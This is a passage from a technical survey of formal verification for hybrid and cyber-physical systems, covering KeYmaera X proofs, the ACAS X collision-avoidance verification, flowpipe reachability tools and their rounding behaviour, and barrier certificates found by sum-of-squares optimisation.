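which is conservation of energy with the mass divided out. The ball starts at x = H with v = 0, so both sides equal 2gH. During flight, the left side changes at the rate 2gv, and the right side at −2v(−g), which is also 2gv. A bounce turns v into −v and leaves v² unchanged. Finally, v² is never negative, so 2gx ≤ 2gH, and since g is positive, x ≤ H.

The proof covers any number of bounces, any height and any strength of gravity, whereas the dReach benchmark of a ball with drag covered 20 jumps. But c = 1 means the ball never loses energy, which Platzer notes is unrealistic. Replacing "=" with "≤" in J fixes this. The flight step stays the same, and a bounce now reduces v², which preserves the inequality. The ball then stays below H for every c between 0 and 1.

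### A small kernel and a large arithmetic solver

KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for dL. Only its kernel, which Platzer puts at under 2,000 lines of code, can declare a formula proved. The user interface, the search for invariants, and the *tactics*, which are programs that search for proofs, are all outside the kernel. The kernel carries out the steps they suggest only if its axioms allow them. A bug in a tactic can therefore waste time or make a proof fail, but it cannot turn a false formula into a theorem.

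The kernel can be small because it stores each axiom as one concrete formula and uses a single substitution mechanism to apply it. *A Uniform Substitution Calculus for Differential Dynamic Logic* (2015) contrasts this with axiom schemata, which stand for infinitely many formulas and need complicated matching code that the user has to trust. Researchers have also checked the soundness of dL's axioms in the general-purpose provers Isabelle/HOL and Coq. Keeping the kernel minimal means that developers have to rebuild conveniences such as lemmas and expandable definitions outside it, as Mitsch (2021) explains in *Implicit and Explicit Proof Management in KeYmaera X*.

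KeYmaera X still relies on outside software for arithmetic. Its proofs end in formulas about real numbers, such as 2gv = −2v(−g), and it sends them to Mathematica or to the SMT solver Z3. If either wrongly reports that a formula is true, KeYmaera X can prove something false. The trusted base therefore includes a program far larger than the kernel. For formulas whose only quantifiers are "for all", users can avoid relying on the solver's answer by having it produce polynomials that prove the formula and checking them separately. Platzer reports that in practice this works only for problems of medium complexity.

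The solvers rely on *quantifier elimination*, which replaces a formula containing "for all" or "there exists" with an equivalent formula without them. For example, "there exists an x with x² + bx + c = 0" becomes b² ≥ 4c. Alfred Tarski showed that this is always possible for polynomials over the real numbers. Unlike dReal, quantifier elimination is exact and needs neither a tolerance δ nor bounded ranges.

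However, the algorithms in practical use take *doubly exponential* time in the number of variables, meaning that the exponent grows exponentially. In cylindrical algebraic decomposition, the standard algorithm, removing one variable requires comparing the polynomials in pairs, which can roughly square their number. Ten polynomials could become about 100 after one variable, 10,000 after two and 10¹⁶ after four. The degrees grow as well. Solvers avoid part of this work, but adding one variable can still turn a problem that takes seconds into one that doesn't finish in any practical amount of time. The person writing the proof therefore spends much of their time simplifying arithmetic.

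### Pegasus: searching without being trusted

In principle, quantifier elimination could also find invariants by taking a polynomial with unknown coefficients and determining whether any values make it an invariant. But each coefficient becomes another variable, and a general polynomial of degree 4 in four variables has 70 coefficients, which is too many for a doubly exponential algorithm.

Sogokon, Mitsch and colleagues (2020), in *Pegasus*, describe a program that searches more cheaply. When KeYmaera X cannot prove a property of a differential equation directly, it calls Pegasus, which looks for:

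- *first integrals*, quantities that stay constant, like the ball's energy;
- *Darboux polynomials*, whose sign cannot change along a trajectory;
- *barrier certificates*, functions whose sign separates reachable states from unsafe ones;
- regions suggested by a *qualitative analysis* of how trajectories cross between parts of the state space.

Pegasus combines these by differential cuts. In one example, it first finds that x₁ > 0 persists, uses this to show that x₂ > 0 persists, and then finds a barrier certificate that works within the remaining region. The result has sharp corners, so no single polynomial certificate could describe it.

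The search for barrier certificates uses numerical optimisation, so its answers are approximate. Pegasus rounds the coefficients to fractions and checks the exact result, and KeYmaera X then proves it independently. Sogokon and colleagues show a candidate that looks correct on a plot of the region around the unsafe states, but a wider plot shows trajectories escaping from it. KeYmaera X would reject such a candidate.

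Sogokon and colleagues tested Pegasus on 150 problems from the literature: 71 with two variables, 30 with three, 35 with between four and 16, and 14 that randomly combine smaller problems. The combined strategy solved 16 problems that no single method solved. They plot their results without stating a total, but they compare running times at the 100 fastest solutions, so the combined strategy solved at least 100 problems. Some of the source papers gave only the equations, so Sogokon and colleagues chose the starting and safe sets for those problems themselves. The success rate may therefore not carry over to industrial problems. Finding an invariant almost always took longer than proving it, which suits a design in which only the proving has to be trustworthy.

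### ACAS X: a proof about a real aircraft system

ACAS X is a collision avoidance system for large aircraft that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed to replace the older TCAS. It gives pilots vertical instructions, such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more", to prevent near collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Its instructions come from a table of scores, optimised in advance, which divides the state space into about 29 million regions.

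The table was too large for a direct proof, so Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, worked out the conditions under which each instruction is safe and then compared the table with them. For an instruction to climb, they considered the lowest path that a compliant pilot could fly, accelerating upwards as gently as allowed and then climbing at the minimum rate. The real aircraft is always on or above this path, so the instruction is safe if the intruder always stays beside or below the danger zone that moves along the path.

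They proved in KeYmaera X that if every instruction satisfies this condition, no near collision ever occurs in their model. The proof covers unlimited time, any sequence of such instructions, and all values of speed, acceleration and the size of the danger zone. Further proofs allow for a delay before the pilot reacts. The model assumes that the intruder's vertical speed and the aircraft's relative horizontal velocity stay constant.

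The condition refers to every future moment, so checking it for each entry in the table would have required repeated quantifier elimination. Jeannin and colleagues therefore derived a set of quantifier-free inequalities by hand and proved them equivalent to the condition. Quantifier elimination could in theory have derived them automatically, but not in a reasonable time. The team had first tried to prove safety directly from the inequalities, and found this much harder. Some formulas had 18 variables, and simplifying arithmetic took most of the effort.

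They then checked the 648 billion states for which the table stores scores, which took about eight days on ten computers with 48 cores each. The first check covered the 196 billion states with no earlier instruction in force. In about 15 billion of them, the table's instruction failed the condition although another would have passed. The designers regarded many of these as false alarms, because ACAS X often starts with a mild instruction and corrects it later. Jeannin and colleagues therefore proved a second condition that allows for a later correction. Between 32 million and 899 million states failed this one, depending on the assumed delays and accelerations. Since both conditions are stricter than necessary, a state that fails them is not always dangerous.

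In one of the failures from the first check, two aircraft are 4,000 feet apart horizontally and closing at 200 feet per second, so they pass each other after 20 seconds. Ours is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute, and the intruder is 600 feet higher and descending at 1,500. If neither pilot reacts, we climb 660 feet while the intruder descends to 100 feet above our starting height, so we pass 560 feet above it. The table's instruction is "do not climb". If our pilot levels off at a quarter of gravity, our aircraft rises only about 68 feet and passes about 32 feet below the intruder, unless ACAS X changes the instruction in time. The ACAS X team had independently found this behavior in simulations and was already addressing it, but simulations could not have established the safe regions.

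Jeannin and colleagues call the comparison a thorough test of the table rather than a verification. ACAS X interpolates between the stored states, and they had no guarantee for the values in between. They also assumed perfect knowledge of both aircraft's positions and speeds. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) addresses a different limitation by using hybrid games, in which the intruder's pilot makes independent decisions that may interfere with safety.

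### From a proof to machine code

A proof about a model does not make the software on a real machine correct. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) present *VeriPhy*, a pipeline that turns a proved dL model into an executable program, and tried it on a commercially available robot.

The robot must not hit an obstacle at distance d. Its controller runs at least once every ε seconds. The controller may choose any speed up to V if d ≥ εV, and it may always stop the robot. The loop invariant d ≥ 0 holds because the robot either stands still or starts with d ≥ εV and moves at most εV before the controller runs again.

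The software that drives the robot may be far more complicated, even a neural network, and nobody has to verify it. ModelPlex, a part of KeYmaera X, uses the model to derive a test that accepts a new speed only if it is 0, or if it is at most V and d ≥ εV. If the software proposes any other speed, the robot stops. A second test compares the sensor readings with the model of the physical world, for example to check that the distance is not shrinking faster than V.

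These tests are formulas about real numbers, which a processor cannot compute exactly, so VeriPhy replaces each number with an interval that contains it. When an interval is too wide to decide a test, the robot can stop, which is always allowed. VeriPhy then translates the program into CakeML, a programming language whose compiler has a machine-checked proof of correctness, and compiles it for ARM or x64 processors. Bohrer and colleagues proved that the translation preserves safety.

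They also proved the correctness of a separate checker for proofs exported from KeYmaera X, so an error in the KeYmaera X kernel alone would not let a false proof through. The remaining trusted base includes the kernels of two other provers, HOL4 and Isabelle/HOL (about 12,000 lines together), a hand-written parser, the arithmetic solver, and the assumption that the driving software cannot overwrite the safety program's memory. Arithmetic solvers that produce proofs would fit into the pipeline, but nobody had made them fast enough.

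The guarantee holds only while the physical world behaves as the model assumes. If somebody pushes an obstacle towards the robot, the second test can detect this, but the robot may not be able to avoid a collision. *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* describes later work based on hybrid games that made the approach more robust and extended it to more models.

### When the effort is worthwhile

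*Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) reports that the ACAS X proof took on the order of hundreds of hours of human work. Sogokon and colleagues say that the manual effort such tools require is one of the chief criticisms of them. Simple systems need much less. For models like the robot, Bohrer and colleagues report that the proof is usually automatic once the user supplies the invariants.

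For a single question about fixed parameters and a short time span, a numerical tool is probably the better choice. Spending hundreds of hours on a proof is easier to justify when it covers many versions of a system. The FAA kept revising the ACAS X tables, but the proved safe regions do not depend on them, so each revised table only has to be compared with those regions. The proof would need new work if the model changed, for example to let aircraft turn.

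Researchers have also reduced the effort for particular kinds of problem. The active corners method automatically generates the quantifier-free inequalities for a given flight path, which Jeannin and colleagues had to derive by hand. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) shows how to transfer the ACAS X safety theorem from the version with quantifiers to the version without them by proving that one model refines the other. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) produces dL proofs about which control actions are safe from zonotopes, sets that numerical tools use to enclose trajectories. KeYmaera X also takes part in an annual friendly competition alongside numerical tools, most recently the one that Geretti, Alexandre Dit Sandretto and colleagues (2026) describe in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*.

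## Flowpipe computation: enclosing every trajectory numerically

A flowpipe tool needs only a model, a set of starting states and a time limit. Unlike a theorem prover, it does not need an invariant. It encloses every trajectory up to the time limit in a chain of sets, called the *flowpipe*, and checks that none of these sets contains an unsafe state. *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis* (Althoff, Frehse and Girard, 2021) describes the technique as numerical integration with sets in place of numbers. The tool moves a whole set of states forward in small time steps and enlarges it at each step to cover approximation errors.

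### One step for a linear system

A linear system has the form x' = Ax + w, where x is the vector of state variables, A is a constant matrix, and w is a disturbance that can change at any moment but stays within a known set W. Without a disturbance, the state after time τ is e^(Aτ)x, where e^(Aτ) is a matrix that the tool computes once.

The tool first computes a set S₀ that contains every state the system passes through during the first step. It forms the *convex hull*, the smallest convex set that contains both the starting set and the states the system can occupy at time τ, the end of the step. It then enlarges the hull by a margin, because trajectories can curve out of it.

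A point that circles the origin according to x' = y, y' = −x shows why the margin is necessary. In a step of τ = 0.1, it moves from (1, 0) along an arc to about (0.995, −0.0998). The straight line between these points lies up to about 0.00125 inside the arc, so the hull alone would miss the states on the arc between them. With τ = 0.05, the gap is only about 0.0003.

Each later set follows from the one before:

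Sₖ = e^(Aτ)Sₖ₋₁ ⊕ τW ⊕ βB

⊕ is the Minkowski sum, which contains every sum of a point from one set and a point from the other. τW is the approximate effect of the disturbance during one step. B is a ball of radius 1, and β is a small number that bounds the error in this approximation. Since β shrinks with the square of τ, halving the step roughly quarters the error per step. It also doubles the number of steps, so the total error falls by about half. This assumes the computer can store every Sₖ exactly.

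### The wrapping effect

The simplest way to store a set is as a box, which gives each variable a range. Suppose a box 0.02 wide, centered at (1, 0), circles the origin without any disturbance, turning 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) per step. To store the tilted square as a box after the first step, the tool must enclose it in an upright square, which is wider by a factor of cos 0.1 + sin 0.1 ≈ 1.095. The next step turns this larger square, including corners that no trajectory reaches, and the tool encloses it again.

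After 63 steps, or about one revolution, the box has grown roughly 300-fold to a width of 6, three times the diameter of the circle on which its centre moves. The true set has not grown and is almost exactly back where it started.

This is the *wrapping effect*, and smaller steps do not eliminate it. With τ = 0.01, each enclosure enlarges the box less, but a revolution takes 628 steps and the box still grows about 500-fold.

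### From polyhedra to zonotopes and support functions

HyTech and PHAVer stored sets as polyhedra, which can follow a rotation exactly, but the Minkowski sum of two polyhedra is hard to compute. A program can store a polyhedron by its faces or by its corners, and a box in 20 variables has 40 faces but more than a million corners. In the comparison by Althoff and colleagues, the time to compute the sum grows exponentially with the number of variables in either format.

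A *zonotope* consists of a centre and a list of vectors called generators. It contains every point obtained by multiplying each generator by some number between −1 and 1 and adding the results to the centre. The box around (1, 0) is a zonotope with generators (0.01, 0) and (0, 0.01). To rotate it, the tool rotates the centre and the generators, which become about (0.00995, −0.001) and (0.001, 0.00995) after one step. Rotation doesn't change their lengths, so the set does not grow. To add two zonotopes, the tool adds their centres and joins their lists of generators. Storing the 20-variable box takes only 420 numbers. Antoine Girard introduced this approach in *Reachability of Uncertain Linear Systems Using Zonotopes* (2005).

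However, when a system has disturbances, each step adds generators, and the tool has to multiply all of them by the matrix at the next step, so the total work grows with the square of the number of steps. Tools usually limit the number of generators and replace a zonotope that exceeds the limit with a simpler one that contains it, which brings back some wrapping.

For a linear system whose matrix stays constant, the tool can avoid this by tracking the starting set and the disturbances separately. It repeatedly rotates one step's worth of disturbance and adds each result to a running total, but it never rotates the total. If it simplifies the disturbance sets before adding them, the errors add up instead of multiplying. Suppose a disturbance pushes the circling point at a rate of up to 0.01 in each direction. After one revolution, the running total correctly gives a change in x or y of up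 to about 0.08. If the tool kept the total as a box and rotated it at every step, it would compute a change of more than 3.

*Support functions* avoid storing the moving set. The support function of a set gives, for any direction, how far the set extends that way. Its values in several directions define a polyhedron that contains the set. The tool can find how far the rotated set extends in some direction by rotating that direction backwards and looking up the value for the original set. For a Minkowski sum, it adds the two sets' values. SpaceEx, a later tool by Frehse and his colleagues, uses this method. The method suits requirements that concern only a few quantities, since each needs only one or two directions. In the 2026 competition report on linear systems, for example, CORA, a MATLAB toolbox from the Technical University of Munich, used support functions to bound the temperature at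 one point of a heated block with 125,000 variables.

### Nonlinear systems and Taylor models

No single matrix maps every state of a nonlinear system to its later state. Some tools therefore approximate the system's solution with a *Taylor model*, which is a polynomial plus an interval that bounds the polynomial's error.

For example, a body that only air drag slows down might follow v' = −v², with a starting speed v₀ between 0.9 and 1.1. For the first 0.1 seconds, a tool could approximate its speed by the polynomial

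p = v₀ − v₀²t + v₀³t²

It then has to find an interval I such that the true speed always lies in p + I. It starts with a guess, such as [−0.002, 0.002], and tests it with the *Picard operator*, which takes a candidate trajectory v(t) and returns v₀ minus the integral of v² from 0 to t. The true solution is the only candidate that the operator leaves unchanged, and applying the operator repeatedly to any candidate produces trajectories that approach it.

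When we apply the operator to every candidate in p + I, the results lie within p plus about [−0.0019, 0.0005]. This interval is inside the guess, so applying the operator repeatedly never leaves the enclosure, which must therefore contain the true solution. With a guess of [−0.001, 0.001], the results would extend down to about p − 0.0017, which is outside the guess, so the test would fail and the tool would try a wider interval or a shorter step.

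The polynomial keeps v₀ as a symbol, so it preserves how later speeds depend on the starting speed, and wrapping affects only the interval. Flow\* limits wrapping further by keeping the intervals from many steps in symbolic form before combining them. JuliaReach computes its polynomial with ordinary, unchecked integration, then establishes the error bound with interval arithmetic and the Picard test, so a poor polynomial can make the test fail but cannot make the enclosure wrong.

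Other tools approximate the differential equation instead of its solution. CORA can replace the equation with a linear one near the current set, treat the difference as a disturbance and compute the next set from the linear equation. For example, v² equals 1 + 2(v − 1) + (v − 1)², and the linear equation near v = 1 omits the last term, which is at most 0.01 for speeds within 0.1 of 1 and 0.04 for speeds within 0.2. A set that becomes twice as wide therefore has four times the error, which widens it further. If the system's trajectories do not converge fast enough, the enclosure keeps widening until it is too large to be useful.

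One remedy is to keep the quadratic terms, but these bend the set, and zonotopes cannot represent it exactly because they are convex. In this case, CORA uses *polynomial zonotopes*, which may multiply generators by powers and products of the coefficients. For example, the points (a, a²) with a between −1 and 1 form a polynomial zonotope shaped like an arc. Any convex set that contains the arc also contains (0, 1), which isn't on it.

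Another remedy is to split the starting set. *ARCH-COMP20 Category Report* (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2020) compares the tools in that year's friendly competition on an enzyme model with seven variables. When each variable could start within 0.01 of its central value, the C++ library Ariadne took 4.8 seconds. When the range was ±0.1, Ariadne split the starting set once along every variable, into 128 pieces, and took 1,066 seconds. CORA linearised the equations for the small set and took 1.8 seconds. For the large set it switched to polynomial zonotopes and took 39 seconds.

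Enclosures also give only a range for quantities that never change. In a chemical reaction model in the 2023 competition, the three concentrations always add up to 1. Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues (2023), in *ARCH-COMP23 Category Report*, record that Ariadne took 464 seconds on the most difficult version to enclose the sum in a range about 0.00001 wide. JuliaReach narrowed the range to about a billionth in 4,413 seconds. KeYmaera X proved in 0.3 seconds that the sum stays exactly constant for all reaction rates, but its proof does not bound the individual concentrations, which the numerical tools enclosed.

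### Mode switches

For a hybrid system, the tool runs the same kind of loop as HyTech, but encloses each flow in a flowpipe instead of computing it exactly. It intersects the sets of the flowpipe with each *guard*, the condition under which a jump can happen, and applies the jump. It then computes a flowpipe in the new mode, unless an earlier set already contains the states after the jump.

The thermostat heats from 2 degrees to 3, cools to 1 and heats to 3 again. The tool has already explored cooling from 3 degrees, so the search ends and the result holds for unlimited time. With a clock variable, as in the requirement about heating time, every cycle produces new states, so the user has to set a limit.

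Suppose the thermostat starts anywhere between 1.9 and 2.1 degrees. It takes between 0.372 and 0.438 minutes to reach 3 degrees. With steps of 0.01 minutes, seven sets of the flowpipe touch the guard, and each could start its own flowpipe. If every flowpipe led to seven new ones at each jump, there would be 16,807 flowpipes after five jumps.

Most tools avoid this by merging the sets after a jump into one larger set, which contains states that no trajectory reaches. This is another form of wrapping, and it can recur at every jump. Immler, Althoff and colleagues (2018), in *ARCH-COMP18 Category Report*, describe a spacecraft that approaches a space station and changes its controller at a distance of 100 metres. One tool calculated that the change happens between 108.66 and 111.71 minutes after the start, with a sideways position between −35.04 and −28.43 metres. It stored these ranges and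 those of the two velocities as a box. The box therefore includes the earliest change combined with the greatest offset and the highest speed, even if no trajectory combines them.

In the 2020 version, the spacecraft could abort its approach at any time between 120 and 150 minutes. Ariadne generated too many sets to finish, because it had no way to merge them. JuliaReach merged its sets into 29 boxes and finished in 20 seconds.

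The intersection of a zonotope with a guard may not be a zonotope. For example, a plane can cut a cube in a triangle, which is not a zonotope because zonotopes are symmetric about their centres. The tool then has to enclose the triangle in a larger set, which adds error. Smaller time steps do not remove this error. Splitting the starting set into smaller sets reduces it, but each one needs its own flowpipe. CORA can use *constrained zonotopes*, which add linear equations that the coefficients must satisfy. These represent such intersections exactly but require more computation.

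A trajectory that barely touches a guard causes a different difficulty. In one of the 2020 benchmarks, the populations of predators and prey follow a closed curve that passes just outside a circular guard. Because the starting state is slightly uncertain, some trajectories enter the circle and others miss it, so a sound tool has to follow both. Althoff and colleagues list many guard intersections and large starting sets for nonlinear systems among the field's open problems. Both are especially relevant to systems that contain neural networks.

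### What the tools do about rounding

All of these methods are sound on paper. On a computer, the matrix e^(Aτ), the generators and the error bounds are floating-point numbers, and rounding could shift a boundary inward. As in dReal, the standard defence is to round every bound outward. The 2018, 2020 and 2023 competition reports describe how each tool handles this:

| Tool | Treatment of rounding |
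|---|---|
| Ariadne | Controls the rounding of every numerical operation |
| DynIbex | Includes round-off error in its enclosures |
| Flow\* | Stores real numbers as intervals that contain them |
| JuliaReach (Taylor models) | Interval arithmetic with directed rounding |
| Isabelle/HOL | Machine-checked proof covers round-off error |
| CORA | Ordinary floating point, with no allowance for rounding |

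Flow\*'s developers wrote in 2018 that they planned to improve their estimates of round-off error to make the tool more stable. CORA's developers say it is meant for fast prototyping of new algorithms, where "the effect of rounding errors is usually negligible". CORA uses interval arithmetic to bound its linearisation errors, but without outward rounding the bounds can be slightly too small.

The developers' argument is reasonable for most problems. A single floating-point operation has a relative error of about 10⁻¹⁶. In the 2018 report, Flow\* solved a two-variable benchmark with an error of at most about 0.012 in its last enclosure, which is about fourteen orders of magnitude larger. An enclosure with this much margin will normally still contain the true states if rounding moves its boundary slightly.

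The enclosure does not always have enough slack to absorb rounding errors. A zonotope follows the circling point exactly, so rounding could put its corners slightly inside the true set. This changes the verdict only if the unsafe states begin within about 10⁻¹⁵ of the boundary, but some requirements have no margin, as in the water tank.

Rounding errors can also grow during a computation. *ARCH-COMP21 Category Report* (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2021) describes this happening in Kaa, a Python tool that encloses sets in intersections of slanted boxes. One of Kaa's strategies was numerically unstable on a pair of coupled oscillators because it had to invert matrices that greatly magnify small errors. The problem was obvious in this case because Kaa could not produce a useful result.

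Verse, a Python library that took part in 2023, has a potentially larger source of error. It runs a finite number of simulations and encloses the trajectories between them using a bound on how fast neighbouring trajectories can separate. Platzer and Clarke showed that such a method needs a known bound of this kind, but Verse estimates it from simulation data with a probabilistic algorithm. If the estimate is too low, the enclosure can miss real trajectories, and outward rounding would not prevent this.

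### An integrator with a machine-checked proof

Careful rounding does not protect against bugs in the program. In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published three differential equations, a simplified model of the atmosphere, whose solutions seemed to be chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in the starting state lead to completely different behaviour later. Warwick Tucker proved that they are chaotic with a C++ program that used interval arithmetic. He later found and fixed several bugs in the program (Immler, 2018, *A Verified ODE Solver and the Lorenz Attractor*).

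Fabian Immler wrote an integrator and proved its correctness in Isabelle/HOL. The proof connects the executable algorithm to a formal theory of differential equations and accounts for every approximation, including individual rounding errors.

The integrator uses *Runge–Kutta methods*, which evaluate the differential equation at several points within a step and combine the results. It performs these calculations on sets using *affine arithmetic*, which writes each quantity as a central value plus multiples of shared unknowns between −1 and 1, so the sets are zonotopes. If x lies between 1 and 2, affine arithmetic computes x − x as 0, whereas interval arithmetic gives [−1, 1]. The integrator adds bounds for the rounding error and the error of the Runge–Kutta formula, adapts its step size, and splits sets that grow too large.

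Immler used it to certify Tucker's computations. Tucker divided a region of a horizontal plane through the attractor into many small rectangles. For each rectangle, the program encloses all trajectories until they return to the plane and checks that they land inside the region. This shows that solutions starting in the region keep coming back to it. The program also bounds how strongly nearby trajectories spread apart. Some trajectories approach the origin and would take infinitely long to reach it, so a program that advances in time steps can't follow them to the end. Tucker analyzed the flow in a small cube around the origin by hand, and Immler's formal proof did not include that analysis.

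Immler and colleagues did not expect competitive running times, because the integrator includes few optimisations and does not use the most advanced algorithms. In the 2018 competition, where the tools ran on different computers, both it and Flow\* took 1.5 seconds on the benchmark with two variables. On the spacecraft benchmark it took 395 seconds, against 18.7 for Flow\* and 14.8 for CORA. The developers had to treat each mode separately, since the integrator does not handle jumps automatically.

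The 2020 comparison is more reliable, because the other tools shared one machine. The organisers ran Isabelle/HOL on a laptop and scaled its times, using Flow\* as a reference. These are the times in seconds:

| Benchmark | Isabelle/HOL | DynIbex | CORA | Flow\* | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plankton, 3 variables, uncertain start | 11 | 12 | 16 | 4.1 | 1.5 |
| Enzymes, 7 variables, start ±0.01 | 8.1 | 10 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
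| Enzymes, start ±0.05 | 13 | 27 | 7.6 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Enzymes, start ±0.1 | 575 | 1,535 | 39 | 4.0 | 1.4 |
| Quadcopter, 12 variables, start ±0.4 | 36 | 862 | 5.4 | 5.3 | 1.9 |
| Coupled oscillators, 4 variables, easier version | Not solved | 517 | 8.0 | 3.6 | 0.4 |

DynIbex is the closest unverified counterpart to Isabelle/HOL, because it also combines Runge–Kutta methods with affine arithmetic. Isabelle/HOL was faster on five of the six problems, although DynIbex solved the oscillators and Isabelle/HOL did not. Both were much slower than the other three tools on the largest enzyme problem, which suggests that the choice of algorithm added more time than the verification did. On that problem, one concentration began in a range 0.2 wide and ended in an enclosure 0.87 wide in Isabelle/HOL, 2.07 in DynIbex, and only 0.033 in JuliaReach. This suggests that the choice of algorithm also affected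 precision more than the verification did. Verified versions of the better algorithms might close much of this gap, but somebody would have to prove those algorithms correct. Neither Isabelle/HOL nor Flow\* took part in 2021.

### Has rounding ever caused a wrong verdict?

The 2018 and 2020 competition reports describe no case in which a rounding error led a tool to call an unsafe system safe. This is only weak evidence that such errors do not happen, because the competitions could easily miss them. In most benchmarks, the task is to prove a property that the developers believe to be true, and if the system is safe, a faulty proof gives the same verdict as a valid one. An independent team reruns the tools, but running the same program on the same input would probably repeat any rounding error.

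The 2026 competition also included randomly generated problems the developers had not seen in advance. Some are unsafe by design, with the unsafe states attached to a set the system is certain to reach. These problems can expose a serious mistake in an algorithm, but they are unlikely to reveal a rounding error, which would matter only if the reachable and unsafe states overlapped by something like 10⁻¹⁵.

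## Sum-of-squares optimisation: certificates from approximate solvers

A flowpipe tool encloses trajectories up to a time limit. A barrier certificate is a function whose sign separates the reachable states from the unsafe ones. It covers unlimited time, and checking it does not require computing trajectories. Numerical optimisation can often find such a function, so the user does not have to invent an invariant for a theorem prover. But the optimiser's output is approximate, so the function it returns may slightly violate the inequalities that a certificate must satisfy.

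### Barrier certificates and Lyapunov functions

Prajna and Jadbabaie, in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, consider a system x' = f(x, d), where d is a disturbance that can change at any moment. The system is safe if there is a function B of the state such that

- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x,
- B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state x, and
- B never increases along a trajectory, which means that (∂B/∂x)·f(x, d) ≤ 0 for every x and d.

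Suppose x' = x − x³, so x drifts towards 1 or −1 unless it starts at 0. It starts between −½ and ½, and the states with |x| ≥ 2 are unsafe. The function B = (x² − 1)² − 1.1 is a barrier certificate. It is at most −0.1 on the starting states and at least 7.9 on the unsafe ones. By the chain rule, B changes at the rate 4x(x² − 1)(x − x³) = −4x²(x² − 1)², which is never positive.

The simpler function x² − 2.25 does not meet the last condition, because it increases while x moves from ½ to 1. Prajna and Jadbabaie also give a weaker version, in which the rate only has to be at most zero where B = 0. The simpler function meets this version because it decreases at x = ±1.5. But the weaker version is unsound as stated. A counterexample is x' = 1 with initial state −1, unsafe state 1 and B = x³. B is negative at the initial state, positive at the unsafe state, and zero only at x = 0, where its rate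 of change, 3x², is also zero. All the conditions hold, yet x reaches the unsafe state after two time units. Checking for rounding errors would not reveal this mistake, because the arithmetic is correct. Requiring B to decrease strictly wherever B = 0 repairs the theorem.

Certificates are also easier to search for under the stronger version. If two functions satisfy it, so does their average, so the certificates form a convex set and an optimiser cannot get stuck at a poor local solution. For the weaker version, Prajna and Jadbabaie use an iterative method that starts from a solution to the stronger one.

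In a hybrid system each mode has its own function, which has to meet the conditions only within that mode's invariant. A jump must not take the state from a value at or below zero in one mode to a positive value in the next. (PRoTECT, one of the tools in the annual friendly competition, searches for barrier certificates.)

A Lyapunov function V proves stability in a similar way. V is zero at the equilibrium. Everywhere else, V is positive and its rate of change along trajectories is negative. Trajectories that start close enough to the equilibrium therefore stay near it and converge to it. V and B are usually polynomials, but they can also be neural networks.

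### Searching with squares

Each of these conditions requires some function to be nonnegative. For polynomials, quantifier elimination could decide this exactly but usually takes too long. It is much easier to try to write the polynomial as a sum of squares (SOS), which is never negative.

Take p = x⁴ − 2x² + 2 and list the *monomials* 1, x and x². The following table assigns a number to each pair of them:

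| | 1 | x | x² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | −1.25 |
| x | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| x² | −1.25 | 0 | 1 |

If we multiply each number by the monomials of its row and column and add up the results, we get p. The coefficient of x², for example, is 0.5 − 1.25 − 1.25 = −2. A table Q with this property is a *Gram matrix* of p. If z is the vector of monomials, then p = zᵀQz.

Q is *positive semidefinite* if zᵀQz is nonnegative for every list of numbers z, whether or not z has the form 1, x, x². If p has a positive semidefinite Gram matrix, then p is never negative, and the matrix can be used to write p as a sum of squares. Here p = (x² − 1.25)² + 0.5x² + 0.4375. Conversely, every sum of squares has a positive semidefinite Gram matrix. Replacing the middle entry in the table with any number t, and the top-right and bottom-left entries with −(2 + t)/2, also gives a Gram matrix of p, which is positive semidefinite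 for t between 0 and about 0.83.

A *semidefinite program* (SDP) is the problem of finding a positive semidefinite matrix whose entries satisfy given linear equations, sometimes while optimising a linear function of those entries. Matching the coefficients of p gives such equations. *Synthesizing Invariants for Polynomial Programs by Semidefinite Programming* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) credits Pablo Parrilo with approximating polynomial problems by a series of SDPs in which the degree of the squares increases. Unknown coefficients of B also appear linearly in the equations, so one SDP can find B and the Gram matrices together.

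Some conditions have to hold only on part of the state space. To show that B is positive where x² ≥ 4, we look for a sum of squares s such that B − s·(x² − 4) is also a sum of squares. For the system x' = x − x³, three identities make up the whole proof:

- B − 6(x² − 4) = (x² − 4)² + 7.9, so B is positive on the unsafe states.
- −B − x²(¼ − x²) = 1.75x² + 0.1, so B is negative on the starting states.
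- The rate of change of B is −(2x(x² − 1))², so B never increases.

Anyone can check them by multiplying out, without knowing how the solver found them.

For fixed degrees, the size of the SDP grows only polynomially with the number of state variables, but still quickly. A polynomial of degree 4 in 10 variables needs a Gram matrix with 66 rows. At degree 8, the matrix has 1,001 rows for 10 variables and 10,626 for 20. *Pre- and post-processing sum-of-squares programs*, part of the documentation for the MATLAB optimisation toolbox YALMIP, warns that these problems are often huge and numerically ill-conditioned, so small numerical errors can change the result a lot.

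### True inequalities without a certificate

Every nonnegative polynomial in one variable is a sum of squares, but this fails with more variables. The standard counterexample is the Motzkin polynomial

M = 1 + x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y²

M is never negative, because the average of 1, x⁴y² and x²y⁴ is at least their geometric mean, x²y². If M were a sum of squares, the squared polynomials could contain only the monomials 1, xy, x²y and xy², since the squares of any others would leave terms that nothing cancels. Among products of these four, only (xy)² gives x²y², so the coefficient of x²y² in M would be a sum of squared real numbers. That coefficient is −3, so M is not a sum of squares.

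Emil Artin proved that every nonnegative polynomial is a quotient of two sums of squares, so multiplying by a suitable sum of squares gets around the obstacle. In this case,

(x² + y²)²M = x²y²(x² + y² + 1)(x² + y² − 2)² + (x² − y²)²

and the right side expands into squares.

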